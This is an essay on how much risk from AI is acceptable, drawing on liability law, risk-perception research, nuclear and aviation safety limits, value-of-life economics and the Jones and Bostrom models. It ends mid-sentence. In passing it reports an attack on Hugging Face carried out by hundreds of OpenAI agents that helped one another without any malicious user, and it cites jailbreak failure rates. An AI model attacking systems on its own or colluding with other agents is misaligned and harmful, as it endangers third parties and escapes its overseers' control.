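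Mexico tried to use the same exception. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers for the drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers deliberately helped the dealers break the law, and that knowing some dealers break it and failing to stop them was not enough.

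The "blame the user" argument is law for gun makers only because Congress chose to make it so. Kagan was interpreting the 2005 statute, and did not decide whether gun makers could have prevented the trafficking or whether they ought to pay for it. No equivalent federal statute protects AI companies.

The nuclear industry has stricter rules. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a nuclear plant's operator remains liable for harm that other people cause if the plant's security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should remain responsible for harm from their systems even when other people misuse them. The nuclear rule supports a narrower conclusion, because it covers an operator that fails to keep criminals out. It would fit an AI company that let thieves copy a dangerous model, but it less obviously fits a company whose paying customer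 lied about his plans.

Kierans and colleagues also explain why common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo at stake. By the same reasoning, an AI company that hadn't listed foreseeable misuses couldn't excuse itself by showing that most of its competitors hadn't either.

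Courts are starting to decide how these principles apply to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, partly on the ground that its app was a defective product. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young people, and in the Raine family's case it also blamed the user.

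That defence was not available for the attack on Hugging Face, because there was no malicious user to share the blame. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case is closer to a lawsuit over a car with faulty brakes than to Mexico's lawsuit over guns.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link too difficult to prove, a court can presume it. When a hacker exploits a security flaw in a product, the maker still owes the victim full compensation.

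The directive leaves important gaps. A model that helps a criminal may not be legally defective, since it did what its user asked. Makers can also generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This may often be true of AI models, because their developers don't fully understand them. The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

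No liability system can make a company pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that companies therefore have too little reason to be careful when they could cause more damage than they can pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage, for example, stands to lose only a tenth of that amount. Compulsory insurance deals with this problem for drivers, but no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. Since 1957 the United States has capped the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it. This gets money to victims quickly, but Kierans and colleagues note that it does nothing to limit the damage an accident could do.

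## Whether a tolerated risk is an acceptable one

People can live with a risk for a long time without a good reason to, which weakens the permissive argument that deaths from cars and weapons are acceptable because people live with them. In 1972, when a record 55,600 Americans died on the roads, millions of cars had seat belts that nobody fastened. Americans tolerated those deaths, although they could have prevented a good part of them with almost no effort.

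A defender of the argument might answer that one bad year proves little, but that over decades a society learns which risks are worth taking. The risks it has settled on would then show roughly what it finds acceptable, and regulators could hold a new technology to the same level.

### What people do

The American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr turned this idea into a method. In his 1969 *Science* article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he argued that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. He looked for revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do rather than what they say.

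Starr estimated how many deaths each of several activities caused per hour of exposure, and then put a money value on its benefit. For an activity that people choose, such as skiing, he used the amount an average participant spent on it. For one that they can't easily avoid, such as the supply of electric power, he used the amount it added to a person's yearly income. When he plotted risk against benefit, he saw three patterns:

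- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.
- The accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. If *R* is the risk and *B* the benefit, *R* is proportional to *B*³, so an activity with twice the benefit can carry eight times the risk.
- The death rate from disease seems to act as a yardstick. As car travel became almost universal, its risk settled slightly below that rate.

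Applied to AI, these patterns would support arguments on both sides. People who never chose AI would accept only a thousandth of the risk that skiers accept for the same benefit. But an AI system with ten times the benefit of an older technology could carry a thousand times its risk and still be accepted.

The numbers proved fragile when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, used a computer to refit the curves to Starr's data.

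| Data | Starr's exponent | Refitted exponent | Accepted risk if the benefit doubles, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | 3 | about 1 | about 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | about 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | about 64 times |

Starr had noticed that miners' wages rose with the danger of the work. Most of a miner's wage is for digging coal, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay and found that the remainder rose in simple proportion to the risk. They also found that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, even though the small ones had more accidents.

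The curve for involuntary activities rested on four points: motor vehicles, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes bring no benefit, so Starr placed that point arbitrarily. This left three points, and moving any one of them would change the curve a great deal.

The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross, so the ratio between them changes with the level of benefit. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care about controlling and avoiding a risk, but they considered any fixed ratio speculative.

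Starr's estimates of benefit were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, and Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. Under the cube rule, a tenfold change in benefit changes the accepted risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

His decision to class motor vehicles as involuntary is also questionable. A commuter with no bus would probably agree, but a family out for a Sunday drive might not. Moving cars to the voluntary group would change both curves.

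Starr attached many caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about readers who treated those results as laws of human behaviour.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had already raised a different kind of objection in a Washington Post column, *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970). Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that figure to assess nuclear ones. He assumed that a nuclear accident would cause ten fatal cancers in a population of a million. A nuclear plant would then match the conventional station's yearly death rate if it ran for two and a half years between accidents.

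Lederberg replied that this left out injuries to unborn children and genetic mutations, and that nobody knew whether the fallout could cause five cancers or 500. He also thought Starr had misunderstood the choice people face. Lederberg could make ordinary electricity safer for himself by paying for good wiring and looking after his appliances, but if he wanted to escape the danger of a nuclear accident, he wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate."

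Starr wrote to Lederberg six days after the column appeared. He said his article described the trade-offs society makes without recommending them, and did not argue for nuclear power. He said he had included the power-station calculation to show that owners who want to protect an expensive plant may need to make it safer than the public would demand. He also pointed out that a house needs the same wiring whichever kind of station supplies it. Lederberg's remarks on personal control, he added, were relevant to the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks, which was a main point of the article.

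Starr was right about the wiring, but his defence makes his findings much less useful to the permissive argument. If he was only describing which risks people tolerate, his numbers can't be used to show which risks people have good reason to accept.

### What people say

Asking people is a more direct way to learn whether they accept a risk. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people whether they accepted the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, handguns and nuclear power. The respondents were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands.

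Some participants scored each item's benefit to society and others scored its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and rated the rest in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice the lowest item's benefit or risk. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it would have to change.

Under the instructions, a risk was acceptable if reducing it further was not worth restricting or changing the activity. An unacceptably high risk was one that society should take serious action to reduce, such as by passing a law. Participants therefore couldn't call something too risky merely because they wanted it to be safer.

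Even so, half of their judgments were that the activity was too risky, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. American society allowed all 30 activities, so these people were living with many risks they thought the law should reduce.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. This time only 25.8% of the judgments were "too risky" and 66.4% were "acceptable". This result supports the permissive argument more than the earlier one did, though both samples were small and they differed in make-up. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason for the change is that regulation and better technology had made many of the activities safer. If they are right, people in 2013 were more content with the risks partly because earlier generations had refused to accept the old level of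 risk.

The totals are more trustworthy than the results for single items, some of which are odd enough to suggest a mistake. On average, participants who had scored risks wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer but handguns to be hardly any safer, although they gave handguns the highest risk score. In the same list, skiing needed to become 12 times safer, while smoking didn't need to become any safer.

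The two studies also differ on whether people allow more risk for more benefit, as the permissive argument assumes. In 1978 the acceptable level of risk rose somewhat with perceived benefit (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups), but in 2013 the relationship had disappeared. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed the earlier research in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* and thought it supported Starr on this point. But they found that voluntariness was only one of several things that mattered, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

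To study these influences, the 1978 team had participants rate every item on nine seven-point scales. The ratings clustered into two factors. "Dread" risks can kill many people at once, are likely to be fatal, and frighten people at a gut level. "Unknown" risks are new, have delayed effects, and are poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them. Fox-Glassman and Weber found two similar factors, and their average ratings show that people think about cars, guns, and nuclear power differently.

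| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Motor vehicles | Handguns | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 4.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Old and familiar | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Kills many people at once | 4.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Dreaded | 2.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Participants rated the risk from handguns as fairly voluntary and controllable. That fits gun owners but not most murder victims. A single score for "handguns" covers both groups, so it is weak evidence of whether third parties accept the danger.

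In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how experts and ordinary people rated risks. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Ordinary people's ratings followed it only moderately, because they also gave weight to possible disasters. Almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter thought at least 100,000. A government study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

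Many people probably overestimated the danger, but someone can know the yearly death toll and still reasonably care about how the deaths happen. Whether people chose a risk and whether a society could recover from a disaster are plausible reasons to treat two risks differently. Newness is a weaker reason by itself, although it often means that nobody has enough evidence yet.

Some risk analysts have tried to express the extra weight of disasters with a formula in which an accident that kills *N* people counts as *N*^α separate deaths, with α greater than 1. If α were 1.5, the drowning of all 10,000 people in the hypothetical town below the dam would count as a million separate deaths. Lichtenstein and other colleagues later objected that officials have a moral duty to save as many lives as possible, which means setting α at 1.

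Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula could work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people saw it as a sign of worse accidents to come. The attack on Hugging Face also killed nobody, and it alarmed people for a similar reason.

Neither the 1978 study nor its replication included AI. On their scales, an AI catastrophe would probably be rated much as nuclear power was in 1978. The danger is new, scientists understand it poorly, most people have no control over it, and it could kill a great many at once. Using a chatbot to write a letter would probably score far lower on dread. A person could therefore be content with the AI on her phone and still think the risk from the next frontier model is much too high.

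### Why people live with risks they reject

People sometimes tolerate a risk because they have got used to it. One of the nine scales ran from risks that people "have learned to live with" to those they dread, and motor vehicles scored near the first end. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi complained in *Risk within Reason* that society puts too little effort into reducing voluntary risks such as those from cars and diet. In their view, the toll on the roads partly reflects neglect. They also thought that society overreacts to risks whose size is hard to estimate, including those of frontier technologies, so AI's critics may be overreacting too.

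People may also not know how large a risk is. In the 1980s, when most American drivers didn't wear seat belts, Slovic suggested that they were thinking about one trip at a time. The chance of dying on any one car journey was about 1 in 4 million, according to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, but people made about 50,000 journeys in a lifetime. At the 2025 death rate, an American's chance of dying on the road over 80 years is about 1 in 116. A driver who has never added up the journeys has not really decided that the total risk is worth taking.

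Friedman (2014), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, examined Americans' reactions to 100 public risks, from terrorism to climate change. He argues that their priorities depend more on value judgments about a risk's victims than on mistakes about its size. If so, better statistics alone would not make people accept a risk they had rejected.

The lack of alternatives is a bigger problem for the permissive argument. In much of the United States, a person who won't travel by car can't easily get to work or buy food. She may think the roads are far too dangerous and still drive every day because she would otherwise lose her job. Starr's method would count her as accepting the danger.

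A person who tolerates a risk may also lack the power to change it. A pedestrian can't lower the speed limit on her street, and her vote will rarely decide whether the council does. Even large majorities can fail to get what they want. Most Americans have told pollsters for years that they favour background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them.

Toleration can still be evidence that people accept a risk. It is fairly good evidence when they know about the risk, could reasonably avoid it and could vote to reduce it, yet leave it alone for decades. Commercial flying comes close to meeting these conditions. Cars meet them for some people but not for others. The danger from frontier AI meets hardly any of them, because experts disagree widely about its size, and refusing to use AI does not protect anyone from a catastrophe.

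### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in some industries set an explicit limit on acceptable risk instead of inferring one from people's behaviour. British safety regulators sort risks into three bands. They treat a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below a lower limit as broadly acceptable. Operators have to make a risk between the two limits "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained.

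In its late-1980s guidance on nuclear power stations, Britain's Health and Safety Executive distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk to secure certain benefits, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, and they keep it under review. On this view, the public's toleration of a risk depends on the operator's continued effort to control it.

Ziosi and colleagues give the limits for the UK nuclear industry and for American aviation. Here they are beside some of the actual risks from cars:

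| Figure | Level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US road deaths, 2025 | 1 in 9,300 a year | Actual deaths, averaged over all residents |
| UK nuclear, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 a year | A person's risk of death from a plant |
| US pedestrian deaths, 2025 | 1 in 51,000 a year | Actual deaths, averaged over all residents |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million a year | A person's risk of death from a plant |
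| US aviation limit | 1 in a billion per flight hour | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing |

If a British nuclear plant exposed its neighbours to as much danger as American roads pose, the risk would be just over the regulator's upper limit. British roads are much safer, with an annual risk of death of roughly 1 in 40,000, but that is still about 25 times the level considered broadly acceptable near a nuclear plant.

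The road and nuclear figures measure different things. The road figure includes drivers, who chose to drive and gain a lot from it, while a nuclear plant's neighbours may gain no more from it than anyone else on the grid. The road figure is also based on recorded deaths involving every vehicle in the country, while the nuclear limits apply to the calculated risk from a single plant.

The aviation limit is even harder to compare, because the limit of one in a billion applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically. It doesn't cover pilot error or bad weather, and a single failure could kill hundreds of people. So although American road deaths come to about 330 per billion vehicle hours at an average speed of 30 miles an hour, cars are not 330 times as dangerous as regulators allow airliners to be.

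The aviation figure originally came from the accident record. Airliners had been averaging about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, which allowed one accident caused by system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance.

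Even a written limit can be based on risks that people already tolerate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Starr, in his later work on nuclear power, recommended an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year because it matched the routine risks people normally accept. He treated this as a maximum and wanted designers to aim far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk people face from natural hazards.

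A limit on individual risk would also be too weak for a technology that could kill everyone at once. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, it would not exceed the upper limit on individual risk for a British nuclear plant. Britain's nuclear regulator addresses a smaller version of this problem with separate targets for societal risk. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, its upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and its lower level is 1 in 10 million.

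### Capability thresholds for AI

AI companies have no equivalent limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that describe when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a response from the developer. A threshold might be, for example, the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

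Developers judge risk by a model's capabilities because they can test them, for example by giving the model a hacking task and seeing whether it succeeds. They can't observe the chance that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster, which depends on how many people want to, what else they need and how well everyone else is prepared.

Nuclear engineers face rare disasters too, but they can break a reactor into parts whose failure rates they know. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100, and they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts like this. Its failures may not be independent either, as OpenAI found when hundreds of its agents helped each other attack Hugging Face.

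The same capability can carry very different risks, which is a problem for capability thresholds. Suppose that an unaided attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a new model raises this to 1 in 1,000. If 100 people attempt an attack each year, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to nearly 10%. If only ten people try, it rises from about 0.1% to 1%. A capability test would give the same result in both cases.

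Many thresholds are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies a real concern but puts no number on it. Two companies could apply this threshold to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Meta's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the ways a model might cause them. Its test is how far the model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This measures marginal risk, so the result depends on what other models can already do.

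According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies stop a release or further development when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that each require stricter safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The code requires this margin because testers may miss some of what a model can do, people may find ways to make it more capable after release, and safeguards may fail. Companies also tend to judge each danger separately, without asking whether several tolerable risks add up to an intolerable one.

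Several researchers have proposed putting numbers on AI's risks. Under the EU code, developers can already express a risk as a range of probabilities combined with a range of losses, though they can also use words such as "moderate". Other proposals would require a developer to argue, with evidence, that the chance of its system causing a catastrophe during a set period is below a stated limit.

A limit like those in the nuclear industry would be very hard for AI to meet. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% without new safeguards, or nearly 5% a year. That is thousands of times the British nuclear regulator's upper level for accidents that kill 100 people. The comparison is loose, because the experts were judging a whole industry and counted financial and political disasters as well as deaths. Even so, the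 true risk would have to be far below their estimate for AI to come close to the standard for a nuclear plant.

### The charge that an arms race is weakening safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, think the lack of numerical limits has let AI companies decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable. They say that the companies and some AI safety groups justify this by arguing that slowing down would be more dangerous, given a race with China. Their main concern is military use, where a faulty model could lead to attacks on the wrong people. They also warn that military standards influence civilian ones.

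Khlaaf and Myers West use Starr as a counterexample. He helped develop the atomic bomb and worked during an actual nuclear arms race, yet he did not think the race justified looser limits. He believed that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. He saw experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to the way AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The limit on risk is set first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. They say that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this by using safety cases to set targets, and that companies promise to avoid "catastrophe" without saying exactly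 what would count as one.

Engineers use safety integrity levels to specify how often protective equipment, such as an emergency shutdown system, may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest only between 0.001% and 0.01%. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% failure rate against jailbreaks would put its refusals in the lowest level. This comparison is a little harsh on OpenAI, because refusals are only one of its safeguards and the testers were trying to defeat them. But it gives a sense of how far AI safeguards are from the ones that protect a chemical plant.

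Part of the charge is persuasive. OpenAI's rule that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model is a clear case of competition affecting a safety standard. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, and an aircraft maker can't loosen that limit because a competitor has built a less safe plane.

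Khlaaf and Myers West make the history sound tidier than it was, though. Nuclear power, like AI, spread before anyone agreed on a limit. America's first full-scale commercial nuclear plant started up in 1957, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss the idea that models might cause harm autonomously as speculation that distracts from proper engineering. That position was easier to defend in April 2025, before the Hugging Face attack. And many of the people who worry most about extinction want far stricter limits.

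The best defense of capability thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI's risks well enough to enforce a numerical limit. If honest estimates for the same model range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, nobody could tell whether the model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and a company could pick the method that gave it a passing figure. A false number might be worse than an admittedly vague threshold, because people would trust it more.

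Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would first state how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help choose their capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. This would at least make them say what level of risk they are aiming for. It wouldn't answer the complaint that companies choose the figure themselves, but a government could choose it instead without changing the rest of the scheme.

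Some parts of AI risk are also much less uncertain than others. Testers can measure how often a model's refusals fail or how often an agent gets out of its test environment, though nobody can measure the yearly chance of extinction. By the same reasoning that applies to robotaxi deaths, a developer would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Automated testing makes that feasible, but the result would hold only for the kinds of attack tested. The safeguard's failure rate against a new kind of attack would be unknown.

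## How much benefit justifies how much risk

The upper limit on risk from a British nuclear plant applies almost regardless of how useful the plant is. Officials settle most other safety questions by comparing costs with benefits. An engineer deciding whether a barrier on a dangerous bend is worth the money needs to put a monetary value on preventing the death it could avert.

### The value of a statistical life

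Analysts usually price a risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people trade for small changes in their own risk, per expected death avoided. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, which is not the price of any particular person's life because nobody knows whose life the money would save.

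The US Department of Transportation uses that figure for 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. Economists estimate such figures largely from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, much as Starr used miners' wages. By the department's figure, a barrier that prevents one death on average is worth building at $5 million but not at $50 million.

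Valued at $14.2 million each, the 36,640 American road deaths of 2025 come to about $520 billion. Spread over the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drove, that is about 16 cents a mile, roughly the cost of petrol at $3.10 a gallon in a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. Most drivers would probably pay another 16 cents a mile rather than give up driving, so by this reckoning the benefits of driving outweigh the deaths. That doesn't justify accepting the present number of deaths, because it would still be worth spending up to $14.2 billion on a measure that prevented 1,000 of them.

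The $14.2 million figure makes sense only for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is unlikely to accept a 1 in 10 chance for $1.42 million, and few people would accept certain death for any sum. Multiplying the figure by the 8.2 billion people alive gives $116 quadrillion, about a thousand times the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that much, so economists need another way to think about a risk of extinction.

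### Trading lives for time

Governments also put an implicit price on life. In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) used the change to estimate how much states valued a life when they accepted a higher risk of death in exchange for faster journeys.

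In the 21 states that raised the speed limit and had complete data, drivers went only about 2 miles an hour faster, an increase of 3.5%, but the death rate rose by roughly 35%. Drivers and passengers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or about $3 million today, with a margin of error of perhaps a third.

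Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat $1.54 million as an upper bound on the value a state placed on a life, because a state that chose the higher speed limit must have valued the hours saved at least as much as the lives lost. Their estimates of the value itself were mostly lower, but very imprecise.

The trade looks worse in hours than in dollars. The 125,000 hours saved per death equal about 14 years. If a typical victim would have lived another 40 years, each death took away nearly three times as much time as drivers saved, and the time they saved was only time spent in a car. At today's official value of a statistical life, an hour would have to be worth about $114 for the states to break even.

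This is evidence of what the public wanted only if legislators knew what they were choosing. A legislator who underestimated the extra deaths would have voted for the higher speed limit without placing a low value on life, and the $1.54 million figure would then partly reflect that underestimate.

### The disputed benefits of guns

The benefits of guns are much harder to establish than those of cars, which clearly get people to work. Owners hunt and shoot for sport, but the benefit that matters most in the American debate is self-defence, and survey estimates of how often people use guns this way differ by far more than a factor of ten.

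The best-known high estimate of defensive gun use comes from a 1993 telephone survey of about 5,000 adults by the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz. About 1.3% said they had used a gun to defend themselves in the past year, which implied 2.5 million defensive uses nationwide. Estimates from the Justice Department's National Crime Victimization Survey have typically been about 65,000 a year.

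The government's figure may be too low because its interviewers ask people how they defended themselves only if they first tell them about a crime against them. A woman who scared off a prowler by showing a gun may not think of that as a crime against her, so she would not be asked. The interviewers also know who the respondents are, so someone who was carrying a gun illegally has a reason not to mention it.

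The high figure has a different weakness, which is that a small share of wrong answers could account for most of it. David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, made this argument in 1997. If the true number were 65,000 among the roughly 190 million adults at the time, fewer than two people in a sample of 5,000 would have defended themselves with a gun that year. But if just 1.3% of the others wrongly said yes, perhaps because they remembered something from two years before, the survey would still give an estimate of about 2.5 million. Hemenway also noted that the answers implied defenders shot about 200,000 criminals a year, more than the total number of people American hospitals treated for gunshot wounds. Kleck replied that people who hide a defensive use may outnumber those who invent one.

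Even an accurate count of reported defensive gun uses would not measure their benefit, because some people who say they defended themselves were escalating a quarrel. Hemenway and his colleagues showed respondents' accounts to five criminal court judges, and a majority of the judges considered about half of the incidents probably illegal.

Estimates of defensive gun use differ enough to change the answer to whether guns are worth it. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the 15,364 gun homicides of 2024 come to about $218 billion. To outweigh them, the average defensive use would have to be worth about $87,000 if there are 2.5 million a year, but about $3.4 million if there are 65,000. The lower value is plausible if a fair number of those uses prevent a rape or a murder. The higher one would require nearly one use in four to save a life. The test is crude because some killers would have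 used another weapon and the total leaves out injuries and suicides, but it explains why people who trust different surveys reach opposite conclusions about guns.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Nobody can survey the benefits of an AI system that does not exist yet, so the Stanford economist Jones (2023) built simple models in *The A.I. Dilemma* to find out what a sensible choice would depend on.

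In the first model, AI makes consumption (the goods and services people use) grow at a rate *g*, but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. The only decision is how many years, *T*, to run the AI. Each person's consumption then grows from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δ*T*).

Jones compares the benefit of faster growth with the risk of extinction by using *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. He divides the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, by 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year. Average American consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if *g*, the growth in consumption it brings, is greater than the expected loss, δ × *v*, where δ is the chance that the AI kills everyone that year.

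Jones sets *g* at 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and tries two values of δ that he describes as completely made up. If δ is 1%, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is worth 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should run it. If δ is 2%, the loss rises to 12%, so they should never switch it on.

In the first case they shouldn't run it forever, because *v* rises as people get richer. They have better lives to lose and less use for more money. They should stop when *v* reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

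- **If γ is 1**, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* rises very slowly. People should run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one in three chance of extinction on the way.
- **If γ is 2**, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk.
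- **If γ is 3**, people should stop after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27% and a risk of about 2%.

The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American today has 6 units of wellbeing a year, and infinite wealth would give her 7. It would be foolish to gamble much of the 6 to gain one more. Starr thought people accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit, but in this model someone already well off should accept very little extra risk even for an enormous gain in income.

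In Jones's second model, people take the risk once, when they switch the AI on, instead of every year. Either everyone dies at once, or people enjoy the benefits from then on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for different effects of AI on growth and the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
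|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For the two higher values of γ, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra money is worth less the more people have, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, so AI would give people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away.

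Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Suppose γ is 2, AI brings infinite consumption, and people give later years almost as much weight as the present. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which means longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

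In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) adds that option in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*. After correcting an error in his code, he found that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

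### Bostrom's case against a long delay

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Nick Bostrom's central argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of these deaths, so people would also die because of a delay. Critics often liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it with risky surgery for a patient who will die without it.

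In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

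A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore works out the best delay when safety research steadily lowers the risk:

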